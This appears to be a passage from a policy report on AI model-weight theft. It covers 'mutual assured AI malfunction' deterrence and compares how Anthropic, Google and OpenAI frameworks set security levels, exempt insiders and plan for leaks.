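In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from racing to dominate through AI. If one country came close to a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and in extreme cases by attacking data centres. Each country would know this and hold back. They called this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

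The idea is attractive mainly because it doesn't require perfect secrecy or security. A state that stole a rival's model would gain less if other states could stop it from using the model to take a decisive lead. Large data centres are also hard to hide and easy to damage, so a threat to damage them is believable.

Threatening to attack data centres is much less useful after a model has leaked. A gang can run a large stolen model on about 32 chips, which a foreign air force is unlikely to find. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies kept elsewhere, and a government can't threaten a thief it hasn't identified. The threat works best against a state that needs many thousands of chips to train its next model.

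Thiergart's warning about sabotage also makes the standoff look unstable. Once AI does much of AI research, a lab that loses weeks or months to sabotage might never catch up, so each side has more reason to strike first. Subtle sabotage could also be hard to tell from ordinary poor results, so a country might miss an attack or blame a rival for its own engineers' mistake.

Deterrence also conflicts with strong security. If every lab were at SL5, it would be harder to sabotage a rival's training by hacking, and the remaining threats would be more violent. A government that relied on this kind of deterrence would still need to protect its labs from criminals, who are not parties to the standoff.

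### What developers promise

The evaluation group METR once counted twelve developers with published policies for managing severe risks from their models (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The policies of the three leading American labs differ a good deal on model theft.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework, alongside the Preparedness Framework |
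| Security for models that help make biological weapons | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections | SL2, plus extra measures | A list of controls, such as encryption and approval by several people |
| Security for models that help with cyberattacks | No separate threshold | SL2, plus extra measures | The same list |
| Security for models that automate AI research | Ambitious security research; recommends about SL4 for the industry | SL3, then SL4 for full automation | The same list |
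| Plan for after a theft of weights | None set out | None set out, though it counts on society adapting | General incident response plans |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company still listed as its latest on 2 December 2026, separates what Anthropic expects to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace world-leading specialists in making new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but for itself it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it wants developers to show that theft wouldn't help even top-tier states cause a catastrophe, and again suggests about SL4. By RAND's definitions, SL4 wouldn't stop those states' top-priority operations.

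Anthropic's four danger thresholds don't include cyberattacks, although it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at them. Anthropic does plan to identify the worst biological threats and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them, which could also help after a theft.

The ASL-3 standard has large exemptions. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows developers' safety practices, quotes an earlier version that excluded both state programmes specifically targeting Anthropic and about ten other groups with similar resources. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state. The same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under the standard. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic couldn't meet the earlier requirements in time. It also pointed out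 that many attackers can hack an employee's account, so the exemption for insiders may also cover outsiders.

Anthropic gave a different reason. Its biological weapons scenario required large numbers of people to have access to an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get that access by bypassing the model's safeguards than through a theft. But if one employee published the weights, everyone would have access to an unguarded model, as happened on a smaller scale with LLaMA.

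Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) matches its recommendations to RAND's goals for each security level, not to RAND's specific measures. The measures it adds to SL2 address insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, and may include dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks. Google presents its levels as a minimum for the whole field, says its own security may commonly exceed them, and thinks they would do little good if other developers ignored them. It may also accept weaker security if less protected public models have similar capabilities.

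OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is harder to compare because it describes controls and general security standards instead of choosing a RAND level. AI Lab Watch similarly complained that the Preparedness Framework didn't specify which attackers its security was supposed to stop. OpenAI comes closest to planning for the aftermath. It has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, and describes how staff investigate and contain an incident, and report it where the law requires. But it doesn't explain what they would do about a copy they couldn't contain.

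AI Lab Watch thought SL3 or SL4 security would be badly inadequate for models that greatly speed up AI research, because a lab whose model had been stolen would have to race the thief and couldn't take the time to be careful. It wanted developers to say what security they would choose if competition weren't a problem. Anthropic's separate recommendations for the industry now partly do that, and they show how far the company's own promises fall short of what it recommends.

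### Does planning for a leak excuse weak security?

A lab that expects society to cope with a leak has a reason to spend less on preventing one. It also has an incentive to spend less, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Brundage observed that if the public never learned of a hack, the company might face no consequences while its users and national security suffered.

Google's framework is the clearest evidence for the charge. Google acknowledges that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but argues that automated defence and "social adaptation as a response to exfiltration" probably make higher security not worth the harm to innovation. It recommends the same security level for dangerous biology, though it admits that defences there are hard to build. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled enough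 to steal it, which overlooks a skilled thief who sells or publishes the weights.

Yet the expectation that people will adapt can justify spending less on security. In the first example, better security saved only 9.8 units instead of 14 once defenders had reduced the damage. Google also uses adaptation to argue for stronger security. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, partly because stealing one could weaken society's ability to adapt, and SL4 for models that can fully automate that research. Anthropic has run the largest known programme of early defensive work, Project Glasswing, and its current policy also promises ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic justified its exemption for insiders by saying that theft was an unlikely route to harm, not that people would adapt, so the exemption isn't evidence that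 it used adaptation as an excuse.

The main weakness in Google's argument is that it lowers its security recommendation before anyone has shown that the adaptation works. Google has done some defensive work, including using its CodeMender tool to write fixes for open-source software. But five weeks after it published the framework, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A lab that relies on adaptation to justify weaker security should have to publish figures like these for its own models, and raise its security if the fixes are late.
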